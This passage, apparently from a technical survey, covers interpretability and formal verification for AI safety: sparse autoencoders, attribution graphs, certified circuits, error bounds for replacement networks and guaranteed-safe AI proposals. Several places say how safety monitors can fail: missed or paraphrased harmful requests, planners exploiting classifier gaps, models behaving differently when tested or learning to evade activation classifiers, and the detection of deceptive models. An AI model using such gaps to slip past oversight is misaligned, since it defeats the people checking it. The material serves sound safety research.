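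In a related problem called feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. Suppose a model represents any US city with a vector $c$ of length 1, and New York with $c + n$, where $n$ also has length 1 and is at right angles to $c$. With separate features for $c$ and $n$, representing New York requires both, for a total activity of 2. A single feature pointing along $c + n$ reproduces the same vector with an activity of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The penalty on activity therefore favors an autoencoder whose "US city" feature is inactive on New York. Similarly, a "harmful request" feature might be inactive on a kind of harm that has its own feature, and a monitor that used only the general feature would miss it.

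One proposed remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains a small dictionary inside a larger one and requires the small one to reconstruct the activations reasonably well by itself. If the small dictionary has room for $c$ but not for a New York feature, its "US city" feature must stay active on New York, because no other feature in the small dictionary can supply $c$. Ameisen and colleagues think autoencoder variants like this may help. In their graphs, they merged related features by hand, which is slow and probably loses information.

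The New York example also shows what a hierarchy of concepts could look like geometrically. All the US cities share the component $c$, and their differences are perpendicular to it, so projecting any of them onto $c$ gives 1. A linear probe could therefore detect the general concept without any information about the specific ones.

This would still be a hierarchy of concepts, not of computation. New York is a kind of US city, but we can't tell from that which the network computes first, or whether it computes either from the other. An attribution graph shows which features the model computes from which others, such as "Texas" from "Dallas", even though Texas is not a more general kind of Dallas. An engineer's block diagram is also a hierarchy of computation. The two kinds of hierarchy can coincide, as they seem to in Haiku's refusals, where general "harmful request" features receive input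 from features for specific kinds of harm.

Each graph covers only one prompt, and connections that hold for all prompts are much harder to find. Multiplying the direction a feature writes by the direction a later feature reads gives a fixed weight between them. But millions of directions share a space with far fewer dimensions, so nearly every pair has some weight, including pairs that are never active on the same text. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that even among the strongest one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in their sample. Weighting each connection by how often its features are active together removes many of these, but it can also hide features that suppress others.

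### Objections to the features

Readable features do not prove that a model has learned anything. Suppose a network assigns every word a random vector and does nothing else. An autoencoder trained on those vectors could recover one feature per word, and people would find every feature easy to label, because the structure comes from the text, not the network. A readability score therefore means little without a comparison score from an untrained network of the same design. The best way to address this problem is to intervene on the features, as in the Dallas example. If the features there had only listed the words in the prompt, they would not have included "Texas", and swapping "Texas" for "California" would not have changed the capital the model named.

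A second objection is that there may be no single correct set of features. Suppose a model stores an object as the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, and the training text mentions only red or blue squares and circles. An autoencoder with four features could learn "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", with two active at a time. It could also learn "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle", with one active at a time. Both versions reconstruct the data perfectly. But given a red triangle, the first correctly activates "red", while the second partly activates both "red square" and "red circle", although the object is neither.

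Ameisen and colleagues treat single features as partial contributors to a mechanism and interpret them in groups, so the exact choice of features matters less. This helps on prompts they have tested, but it doesn't show which features to trust on new ones. The previous section's five-layer model with known units is another reason for caution, because the autoencoder's features were far from the true vectors even though it had the right number of them.

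The third objection is a practical one, that sparse autoencoders perform poorly on classification and steering, which Ameisen and colleagues list among the known shortcomings. The classification result isn't very surprising. Someone who already knows which concept to look for, and has labelled examples, can train a linear probe on the full activations, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Autoencoders make more sense when nobody knows in advance what to look for.

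### A shared vocabulary in the middle layers

In July 2026, Anthropic published evidence that some of the concepts inside its models have a special role. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) draw on global workspace theory from neuroscience, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and that a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace all of them can use. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists associated with the theory, note in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic's report evolved partly in response to their questions.

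The method does not require training a dictionary. For each layer $\ell$, Gurnee and colleagues measure how a small change in the residual stream $h_\ell$ affects the last layer, both at the same token $t$ and at later tokens $t'$, and average over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying this matrix by the table that turns the last layer into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at some point. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. Together they account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

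This small part has a large effect on reasoning. When Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" is active in its middle layers, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

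To test whether directions outside this set would work equally well, the researchers also built a representation of each hidden intermediate by a different method and split it into a part made of word directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variation, changed it on 28 per cent. That fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the word directions fixed, so most of the remainder's effect also passed through them.

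Different computations can also use the same direction. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed the model's answers for the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such functions of countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers elsewhere, or may represent them in a way that doesn't match their word directions. The method also has no single direction for a concept that takes more than one token, such as "prompt injection".

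The model can do many tasks without the shared vocabulary. The researchers gave it a Spanish passage and swapped the word direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In a broader test, the researchers deleted the ten strongest word directions at each token across many layers. Accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but barely changed on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions.

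This is the most encouraging finding so far in large models for a hierarchical description. The shared vocabulary is a comparatively thin pipe inside the residual stream, which the first section described as close to the opposite of a thin pipe. If several computations exchange results as a few named concepts, an engineer could try to write a contract for each computation in those terms, such as "given a country, return its capital".

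But contracts need separate parts at both ends of the channel, and Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown that the rest of the processing consists of clearly encapsulated modules. The Spanish example also shows that the same information can travel by another route. Someone relying on a contract that covered only the shared vocabulary would have wrongly predicted that the continuation would switch to French.

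### How far the findings meet the four tests

None of these features or graphs comes with an error bound that covers a set of inputs. The published figures are averages, or counts of successful interventions. Bounds for replacement networks do exist on a small scale (see "Formal checks of circuits and replacement networks").

The parts combine exactly within one attribution graph, but only because the error terms and attention patterns are fixed. To test the replacement model beyond that case, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in it and in the real model, with attention still fixed in both. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew substantially with each further layer, much like the errors in the forty blocks of the first section.

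The graphs are small, but they rely on large dictionaries of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the computing resources needed for a transcoder with two million features on the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Each feature needs 2,304 numbers to read from the residual stream and another 2,304 for each layer it writes to, which is 13 or 14 layers on average. The transcoder therefore has about 67 billion numbers, around 30 times as many as the model, even though it replaces only the neuron layers.

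Large-model features come closest to passing the test about meaning. A feature for harmful requests is much nearer to the terms of a safety specification than a ReLU's on/off state. But it is hard to know whether a feature's label is right. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made many mistakes when labelling features from examples of text, even for two-digit addition, where they could check every sum. For example, they had labelled the feature for "6 plus 9" as one for any total ending in 5.

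Paraphrasing a sentence can also change which labelled features are active. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase, in five families of small open models. When one word was replaced with a synonym, roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 remained, depending on the model and the type of replacement network. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, roughly 5 to 14 remained. In one example, features about growing a pathogen were replaced by features about workplace culture, so an auditor relying on them would have let a dangerous request through. Some of this change comes from the original model rather than the replacement network, since GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word after 21 per cent of the single-synonym changes.

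## Formal checks of circuits and replacement networks

If an interpretation is itself a network that runs on the same inputs as the original, a verifier can try to prove a bound on the difference between their outputs. Two papers from 2026 do this, one for circuits in small image networks and one for sparse autoencoders and transcoders in language models.

### Pairing a circuit with its network

Programs that search for circuits usually compare the circuit with the network on a list of sample inputs, which can miss large errors nearby. Suppose a network computes

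$$f(x) = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(10x - 10),$$

and the only sample is $x = 1$. The ReLU outputs zero there, so the search deletes it and keeps the circuit $x$, which has no error on the sample. At $x = 1.05$ the network outputs 1.55 and the circuit 1.05.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid this by joining the network $f_G$ and a copy of the circuit $f_C$ into one larger network. Both halves read the same input, and everything outside the circuit stays at a constant, usually zero, in the copy. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that

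$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z,$$

where $Z$ is a set of small boxes around the sample inputs. In the example, with $Z$ running from 0.95 to 1.05, the claim is true for $\delta = 0.5$ and false for $\delta = 0.2$.

Their program starts with the whole network and tries to delete one part at a time, working back from the output. It deletes a part only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still meets the bound. The table compares these certified circuits with circuits that the same search found using only sample inputs. TaxiNet is a network that uses camera images to help steer a taxiing aircraft.

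| Network | Parts | Kept by sampling | Faithful on all of $Z$ | Kept by certified search | Time, sampling | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

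The certified circuits were faithful on all of $Z$ in every case because the program deletes a part only after proving that the circuit stays faithful without it. The more informative result is that they needed, on average, only one to three more parts than the sampled circuits, which often lacked a part that matters on inputs close to the samples.

The guarantee is narrow, though. It covers only three images per circuit and their close neighbours, with each pixel value changing by at most 0.001 to 0.015, depending on the network. When Hadad and colleagues let the pixels of the digits change by 0.05, the average certified circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, nearly the whole network. The tolerance also applies only to the score of the correct class, which may shift by 2 points for photos and digits and by 5 for traffic signs, so the circuit and the network could still choose different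 labels.

The method makes roughly one verifier query per part, and each query takes about 41 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons outside its attention layers. Even if a verifier could answer each query about a model of that size in 45 seconds, one pass over those neurons would take about 19 days.

### Changing the values outside the circuit

Fixing the rest of the network at zero is rather arbitrary. If a deleted neuron always holds a value between 3 and 4 in ordinary runs, setting it to zero creates a state that never occurs. Setting it to its average, 3.5, is more realistic but tests only one value.

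Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, in which the circuit receives a sample input $x_j$ while the parts outside it take their values on another input $z$. The circuit's output must stay within $\delta$ of $f_G(x_j)$ for every $z$ in the region. The verifier again works on a pair of networks, but now the full network receives $z$ and supplies the outside values to the circuit, which receives $x_j$.

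Circuits found by setting the other parts to zero met this standard in 38 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the network, and circuits found by setting those parts to their averages did about as well. Certified circuits again met it every time and were about the same size as the others. On CIFAR-10, however, all three methods kept 64 to 66 of the 72 filters, so the circuits left out very little of the network.

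### Four grades of minimality

A faithful circuit can still contain parts it does not need. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, using a toy network with two input bits. Its six parts are

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0,$$

where $\oplus$ (XOR) gives 1 when its two bits differ. The network XORs all six parts together. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do the two copies of $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which leaves $x_2$.

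| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Deleting at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Deleting any single part breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Deleting any group of parts breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | $v_1$ |

The third row computes $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. Hadad and colleagues use the first five parts to illustrate the weakest grade, but that circuit is also locally minimal. The last two circuits share no parts, so even a strong grade of minimality does not guarantee a unique explanation.

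Higher grades of minimality take more verifier queries. For 72 parts, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about seven queries. Trying to delete each part in turn, and repeating until no single deletion succeeds, gives a locally minimal circuit but can take 2,628 queries.

One pass is enough for subset-minimality if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network lacks this property, because $v_1$ is faithful alone but not together with $v_2$. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds when the verifier checks both guarantees at once, provided that the outside values come from a region at least as large as $Z$ and that any mixture of values from different inputs is also a state the network can reach. The last condition is very demanding, because a network's first layer determines its second. Combining the first layer's values from one input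 with the second layer's from another normally gives a state the network can't reach. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect small circuits in ordinary deep networks, but doesn't guarantee them.

The same property can also be used to look for the smallest faithful circuit. A blocking set is a group of parts whose deletion breaks the network. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is a smallest faithful circuit. In the earlier network with two redundant halves, $A$ and $B$, the only blocking set is the pair, so one half is enough. For 50 images of digits, Hadad and colleagues checked the 4,991 groups of up to three neurons. This gave a lower limit on circuit size, and some circuits from the one-pass search matched it.

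### A language-model circuit built for verification

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, obtained an exact result for a model the size of GPT-2 small, but only after changing the model. The changed model uses attention without exponentials and an activation function closely related to the ReLU. Somani then removed all 25 layer normalisations through further training, which raised the loss by only 0.0087. Finally, Somani replaced the attention patterns of selected heads with short programs that choose which tokens to read, and retrained only those heads' remaining weights.

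The resulting circuit does the same task as the quotation-mark circuit in weight-sparse models. Its three connections run from the tokens to the first layer of neurons, from those neurons to one attention head, and from the head to the scores. On a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, a program proved in exact arithmetic that the circuit always prefers the correct mark and that deleting any one connection gives the wrong mark on 640 of them. It also proved that the choice stays the same if each number in the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01. For a circuit whose last step is linear, checking this takes one division. For example, if the correct mark leads by 3 points and the absolute differences between the two marks' weights add up to 200, the choice stays the same as long as each number changes by less than $3/200 = 0.015$.

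Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would nearly settle the first two claims, so the proof adds most to the third. The model also has another way to close quotes correctly. With the chosen head and a second candidate head deleted, it still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right. An engineer who relied on the verified circuit to explain the whole model would miss this other mechanism.

Somani first tried to extract exact circuits without adding programs. Circuits for quotes passed two tests on 256 new prompts each, but in the final test a circuit with 17 connections was right on only 511 of 512 prompts. It was therefore not exact, though it would have scored 99.8 per cent under sampling. For the similar task of choosing a closing bracket, the only circuit that passed kept all 144 attention heads.

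### Error bounds for replacement networks

Ladner and Althoff verify replacement networks for language models that they leave unchanged. Rewording an input can change which features appear active, so a check on one version of a sentence is not enough. They instead consider a box $H$ around the activations at one layer. A replacement is δ-equivalent to the model on $H$ if

$$\|h - \mathrm{SAE}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{or} \quad \|\mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in H.$$

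The first condition is for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the second is for a transcoder (TC) that approximates a layer of neurons (MLP). The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest error in any coordinate, so too large an error in just one of GPT-2's 768 coordinates breaks the bound.

To prove such a bound, they build a difference network, which runs the model's layer and its replacement side by side and subtracts the outputs. If the layer computes $2x$ and the replacement computes $1.9x$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, the difference is $0.1x$, which is at most 0.1 in absolute value. Bounding the two outputs separately would only show that they differ by at most 3.9.

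The autoencoder for GPT-2 has 24,576 features, and carrying a set of values through all of them would take a lot of memory. Ladner and Althoff avoid this by first bounding each feature and then multiplying the surrounding weight matrices into one 768-by-768 matrix. A typical check took about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. They also used the proof assistant Lean to check the steps they added to the verifier, which has not been done for most entries in the verification competition.

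The exact worst error is usually too hard to compute, so formal checks bound it from above and below. A search for points in the box with large errors gives a lower bound, since the worst error must be at least as large as any error found. The verifier gives an upper bound. If the search finds an error of 3 and the verifier proves that none exceeds 8, the worst error lies between 3 and 8.

At the first layer of GPT-2, the typical upper bound on the autoencoder's error was below 1, about as much as the model's own activations moved in response to rewording. Both the upper and lower bounds grew in later layers, so the later replacements are less accurate, and the increase is not only due to loose bounds. Models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families showed the same trend. For the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, whose autoencoder has 131,072 features, the typical worst error was between 0.06 and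 0.23 for the smallest rewordings.

### Training for a smaller bound

A replacement trained only to reproduce ordinary activations need not be accurate elsewhere in the box. Ladner and Althoff therefore retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 with an extra penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This verification-aware training cut the certified bound by about 90 per cent. The number of features active on an ordinary input also fell, from 74 to 14.

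The remaining bound is still large. In their retraining experiments it was typically about 50, while the typical box extends only 0.69 from its centre in each coordinate. Tests with boxes of fixed size also show what the improvement cost:

| Distance from centre to edge of box | Typical bound, original | Typical bound, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
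| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

The retrained autoencoder did almost three times worse in the smallest box. Ladner and Althoff call the loss of accuracy on ordinary text slight, but it may matter more than the gain in larger boxes to someone who mostly reads features on ordinary text. The results in the last row have no practical use for either version.

### The replacement's error and the model's sensitivity

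Retraining did much less to keep the same features active. Of the 20 strongest features on the original input, only two or three provably stay among the top 20 throughout the box. This need not be the autoencoder's fault. If the model's activations move from $h$ to $h'$, the autoencoder's output changes by

$$\mathrm{SAE}(h') - \mathrm{SAE}(h) = (h' - h) + \big(\mathrm{SAE}(h') - h'\big) - \big(\mathrm{SAE}(h) - h\big).$$

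The first term is the model's change, and each of the other two is at most $\delta$ in size. With $\delta = 0.5$, if the model's value in some coordinate changes by 3, the autoencoder's value must change by between 2 and 4. An accurate replacement for a sensitive model is therefore also sensitive. A replacement whose features never changed would be perfectly stable, but we could learn nothing about the model from it.

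Ladner and Althoff attribute the changing features to the model itself, which often also changes its predicted next word. That is plausible, but the error bound is near 50, so the certificate cannot rule out the autoencoder as a cause. The true number of stable features could also be higher than three. The method counts a feature as retained only if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible strength, even though those others may never all do so at once.

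Even a tiny δ would not show that the features have the right meaning, because δ-equivalence compares only outputs. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, two different sets of features had the same output.

### Guarantees about average loss

A weaker guarantee is available for larger models. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replace the activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure how well the patched model predicts new text. Their upper bound on the original model's average loss is the sum of the patched model's loss, the average gap between the two models' losses, a penalty for features missing from an earlier sample of text, and a margin for sampling error.

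They obtained informative bounds for models up to Llama-3-8B, where "informative" means only that the bound is lower than the loss of a model that guesses uniformly. Uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8, while the ordinary GPT-2-sized model that Somani trained for comparison reached 3.1. A replacement could therefore lose most of what a model has learned and still have an informative bound. Like the probabilistic guarantees of the verifier NNV, these bounds hold only if future text resembles the sample.

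In Llama-3-8B, later layers were easier to certify, the opposite of Ladner and Althoff's trend. The two results are compatible because the Llama-3-8B result concerns average predictions, while Ladner and Althoff's concerns the largest error inside a layer. An error introduced late in a model has fewer layers left to grow through. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found much less difference between layers in GPT-2 small.

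### Joining the layers

Ladner and Althoff's certificates have the form of contracts, each guaranteeing that if a layer's activations lie in a given box, the replacement's error is at most δ. But Ladner and Althoff build each box from a sample of activations recorded at that layer, so there is no proof that every relevant input produces activations inside it.

They propose to close this gap with the same kind of chain that linked blocks A and B in the first section. A verifier would compute a set containing everything one layer can output and check that this set fits inside the box assumed for the next layer. If every check passed, starting from a stated set of inputs, the error bounds would apply to every layer for all those inputs. The checks do not all pass yet. For the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, the assumed boxes are about five times too small.

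Suppose a verifier proves that the first layer's output $y$ lies between −2.5 and 2.5, but the second layer's certificate covers only $y$ between −0.5 and 0.5. The second layer computes $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - 0.5)$, and its replacement computes just $y$. The two agree exactly within the certificate's range, so δ is zero. The certificate is correct, but it doesn't cover $y = 2$, where the model outputs 3.5 and the replacement outputs 2.

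An engineer could widen the assumption to ±2.5 so that it covers the first layer's possible outputs. But δ would then rise from 0 to 2, and the second layer's largest output from 0.5 to 4.5, so the third layer may need a wider box too. More computation might instead show that $y$ never exceeds 2, which would help but still not satisfy the original assumption. Ladner and Althoff also suggest retraining parts of the model to make its outputs less variable. If the first layer kept $y$ within ±0.5, the original certificate would apply unchanged, and the boxes for later layers could shrink.

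Closing the chain would still not certify a model made entirely of replacements, because each check feeds the replacement the original model's activations. Suppose the first layer's replacement is off by 0.1 and passes its output to the second replacement. When the true $y$ is 2.5, the second replacement may receive 2.4 and output 2.4, while the model outputs 4.5. The total error is then 2.1, more than the certified bound of 2. Explaining the model by following features from one replacement to the next therefore also requires a bound on this accumulated error.

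## What safety arguments for advanced AI need from such descriptions

Completing the chain of certificates would show only that a replacement matches the model. The model's safety also depends on how its outputs affect people, computers and the physical world. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power make this wider argument in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Some researchers want that explanation to be a mathematical proof.

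### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building a safety argument from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. In the earlier example of a car approaching a wall, the braking equation is the world model, "the car never reaches the wall" is the specification, and the barrier function supplies the proof.

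Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a sound bound and a proof short enough for people to read. A standard set of tests is at level 2, and a program that searches for inputs that cause failures is at level 4. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where engineers know how much of the space of possible cases they have yet to check.

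Their main complaint about testing is that it can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Showing that failures are rare also takes a lot of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a car drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car could easily drive that far without failing by luck, and 95 per cent confidence takes about three million failure-free miles. Even then, the result holds only if future driving resembles the test, and a system that can recognise a test may behave differently afterwards.

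The proposal does not require anyone to understand the network, because a verifier can treat it as a function. Dividing the system into parts would still make the proof easier, but many learned parts have no specification of their own. For example, nobody can define correct object detection for a self-driving car, although "do not hit anything" is fairly easy to define for the whole car. Dalrymple and colleagues point to work by Sanjit Seshia and others on automatically inferring the parts and the contracts between them. In the runway example, we derived the vision network's contract by hand.

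### Whether the world can be modelled

A proof covers only what its model of the world includes. Suppose engineers prove that a login program admits only people who enter the right eight-letter password. The program compares the letters one at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess with more correct letters at the start. An attacker who times the replies can find the password in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, instead of up to 209 billion. The proof is correct, but its model left out how long the program takes to reply. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge.

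*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physics is next revised. This seems the least pressing version of the objection, since current theories are extremely accurate in the conditions where computers operate. Biology and human behaviour pose a harder problem. For example, the laws of physics alone do not settle whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that also depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure.

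A model can avoid predicting what people will do by allowing for everything they might do. The collision-avoidance benchmark handled the pilot's choices this way. But the more behaviour a model allows for, the less anyone can prove from it. For example, if a chatbot's users might do anything with its answers, almost no useful answer can be proved harmless.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system that is provably safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

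$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in a thousand, this gives only 37 per cent after 1,000 steps. To reach 99.9 per cent over the same number of steps, $\varepsilon$ has to be about one in a million. Somebody also has to establish the value of $\varepsilon$. For a model of society, the evidence would have to come from observation, which has the same weaknesses as testing.

They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then world models accurate enough for the proof must be possible. This argument is less convincing than it looks, because an agent needs good predictions only along the path it takes and can correct its mistakes on the way, whereas a proof has to cover every path, including those on which the agent makes serious mistakes.

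Advocates of world models finally reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but some strategies assume much less than others. For example, engineers need an accurate description of some software and hardware to show that an AI model cannot reach the internet, whereas showing that its advice never does harm requires an accurate description of its readers' lives.

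### Writing down harm

Even with a perfect world model, people would still have to decide which outcomes to forbid. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. The same medical advice can help one reader and injure another, so defining harm directly requires a lot of detail about the world. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful avoids this, but requires finding beliefs inside the network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

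One alternative is to use a trained classifier in place of the definition. The paper places specifications with such components at level 4 on a scale that ends at 7. A classifier that does well in tests can still fail badly when a powerful system searches for outputs it accepts. Suppose a planner has a million possible plans, of which 10,000 are harmful, and the classifier passes all the safe plans and one in a thousand of the harmful ones, so ten harmful plans pass. If the planner chose at random among the plans that pass, it would pick a harmful one about once in 99,000 times. But if the harmful plans score highest on the planner's objective, it will pick one of those ten every time. We could still prove that the planner never chooses a plan the classifier rejects, but that proof wouldn't rule out the ten harmful plans.

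Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal specification of what a system should do. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. This would expose many mistakes, but people would still have to decide which specification was right.

### Proving programs instead of networks

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using neural networks to discover algorithms and write programs, then deploying those programs rather than the networks that wrote them. Each program would come with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification, which would avoid most of the difficulty of verifying networks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs generally won't be neural networks, because the insides of language models "appear far too messy" to verify easily.

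In this scheme, people write the specification with AI assistance, and an AI writes the program and the proof. A separate checker then accepts or rejects the proof. Proofs are much harder to find than to check, and a checker can be a few hundred lines long, so nobody has to trust or understand the AI that wrote the program. People still have to get the specification right. If the specification only requires a sorting program to output a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

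Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce these proofs. Their chips would run only proven code, and their DNA synthesis machines would operate only with a proof of safety. How well this works again depends on the specification. "Never make a sequence on this list of pathogens" is easy to formalise, while "never make anything dangerous" requires a theory of which sequences are dangerous. They recommend starting with well-specified problems, such as proving that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials.

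Nobody needs a hierarchical description of the network for narrow software, but general-purpose AI does require one. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that trained translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to program, and that the knowledge behind this is in a form people can't read. They hope that AI will either write equivalent programs directly or extract them from networks with automated interpretability. So far, automatic extraction has worked only for some small networks trained on simple tasks. Replacing a chatbot with a verified program would require a more complete description than anything else proposed here.

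### The Safeguarded AI programme

The best-funded attempt covered here to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple, first author of the guaranteed-safety paper, was the programme's first director. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

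The programme has since changed direction. ARIA (2025) explained in an interview that it had cancelled a competition to fund a specialised machine-learning team because Dalrymple had come to think he would probably select no applicant. He expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for the team went to software tools instead. She also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

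According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems because fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA says the call for proposals also invited teams to attack verified systems. The programme ends in 2027.

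The revised thesis contains no measured results from the programme itself. Ammann relies on an older precedent, the HACMS project of the US defence research agency DARPA. In that project, verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. According to the thesis, proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, and AI is supposed to change this. One of ARIA's earlier teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes, but ARIA gives no figures for any resulting guarantees.

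The new direction is sensible because software security has unusually clear specifications. But the programme will be less informative about the case that motivated it, in which an advanced AI acts in the physical world under a proven limit on harm.

### What interpretability can add

As long as developers deploy neural networks, looking inside them might help with questions that have no formal specification. Finding a problem is much stronger evidence than finding none. Suppose one model in ten is deceptive, and an interpretability method flags 80 per cent of deceptive models and 5 per cent of honest ones. A flagged model then has a 64 per cent chance of being deceptive, which is a good reason to delay its release, while a model that passes still has a 2.3 per cent chance of being deceptive.

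The 80 per cent figure would probably come from models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. If the method caught only 20 per cent of models that became deceptive without such training, the chance of deception after a clean result would be 8.6 per cent, barely lower than before the test. To rule deception out, researchers need to know how much the method misses. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku illustrate the problem. On a disguised request for malware, the important nodes were mostly error terms.

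A better theory could in principle close this gap. *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* argues that reliable methods for large models may well need such a theory, but that developing it would probably take experienced researchers many years. It describes this work as a bet on advanced AI arriving late. The essay also warns that mathematicians tend to find questions mathematics can answer, which need not be the ones safety engineers ask. ARIA changed its plans within two years because AI was advancing faster than expected, so a bet on late arrival looks worse now than when the essay appeared.

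Developers already use partial methods as monitors. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI runs activation classifiers on every token a monitored model produces and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. Such a classifier can be useful without any account of how the model computes its answer. But it offers no stronger guarantee than any other trained detector, and if developers trained a model to avoid setting it off, the model might learn to represent the same behaviour in a way the classifier misses.

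### The evidence in OpenAI's safety cases

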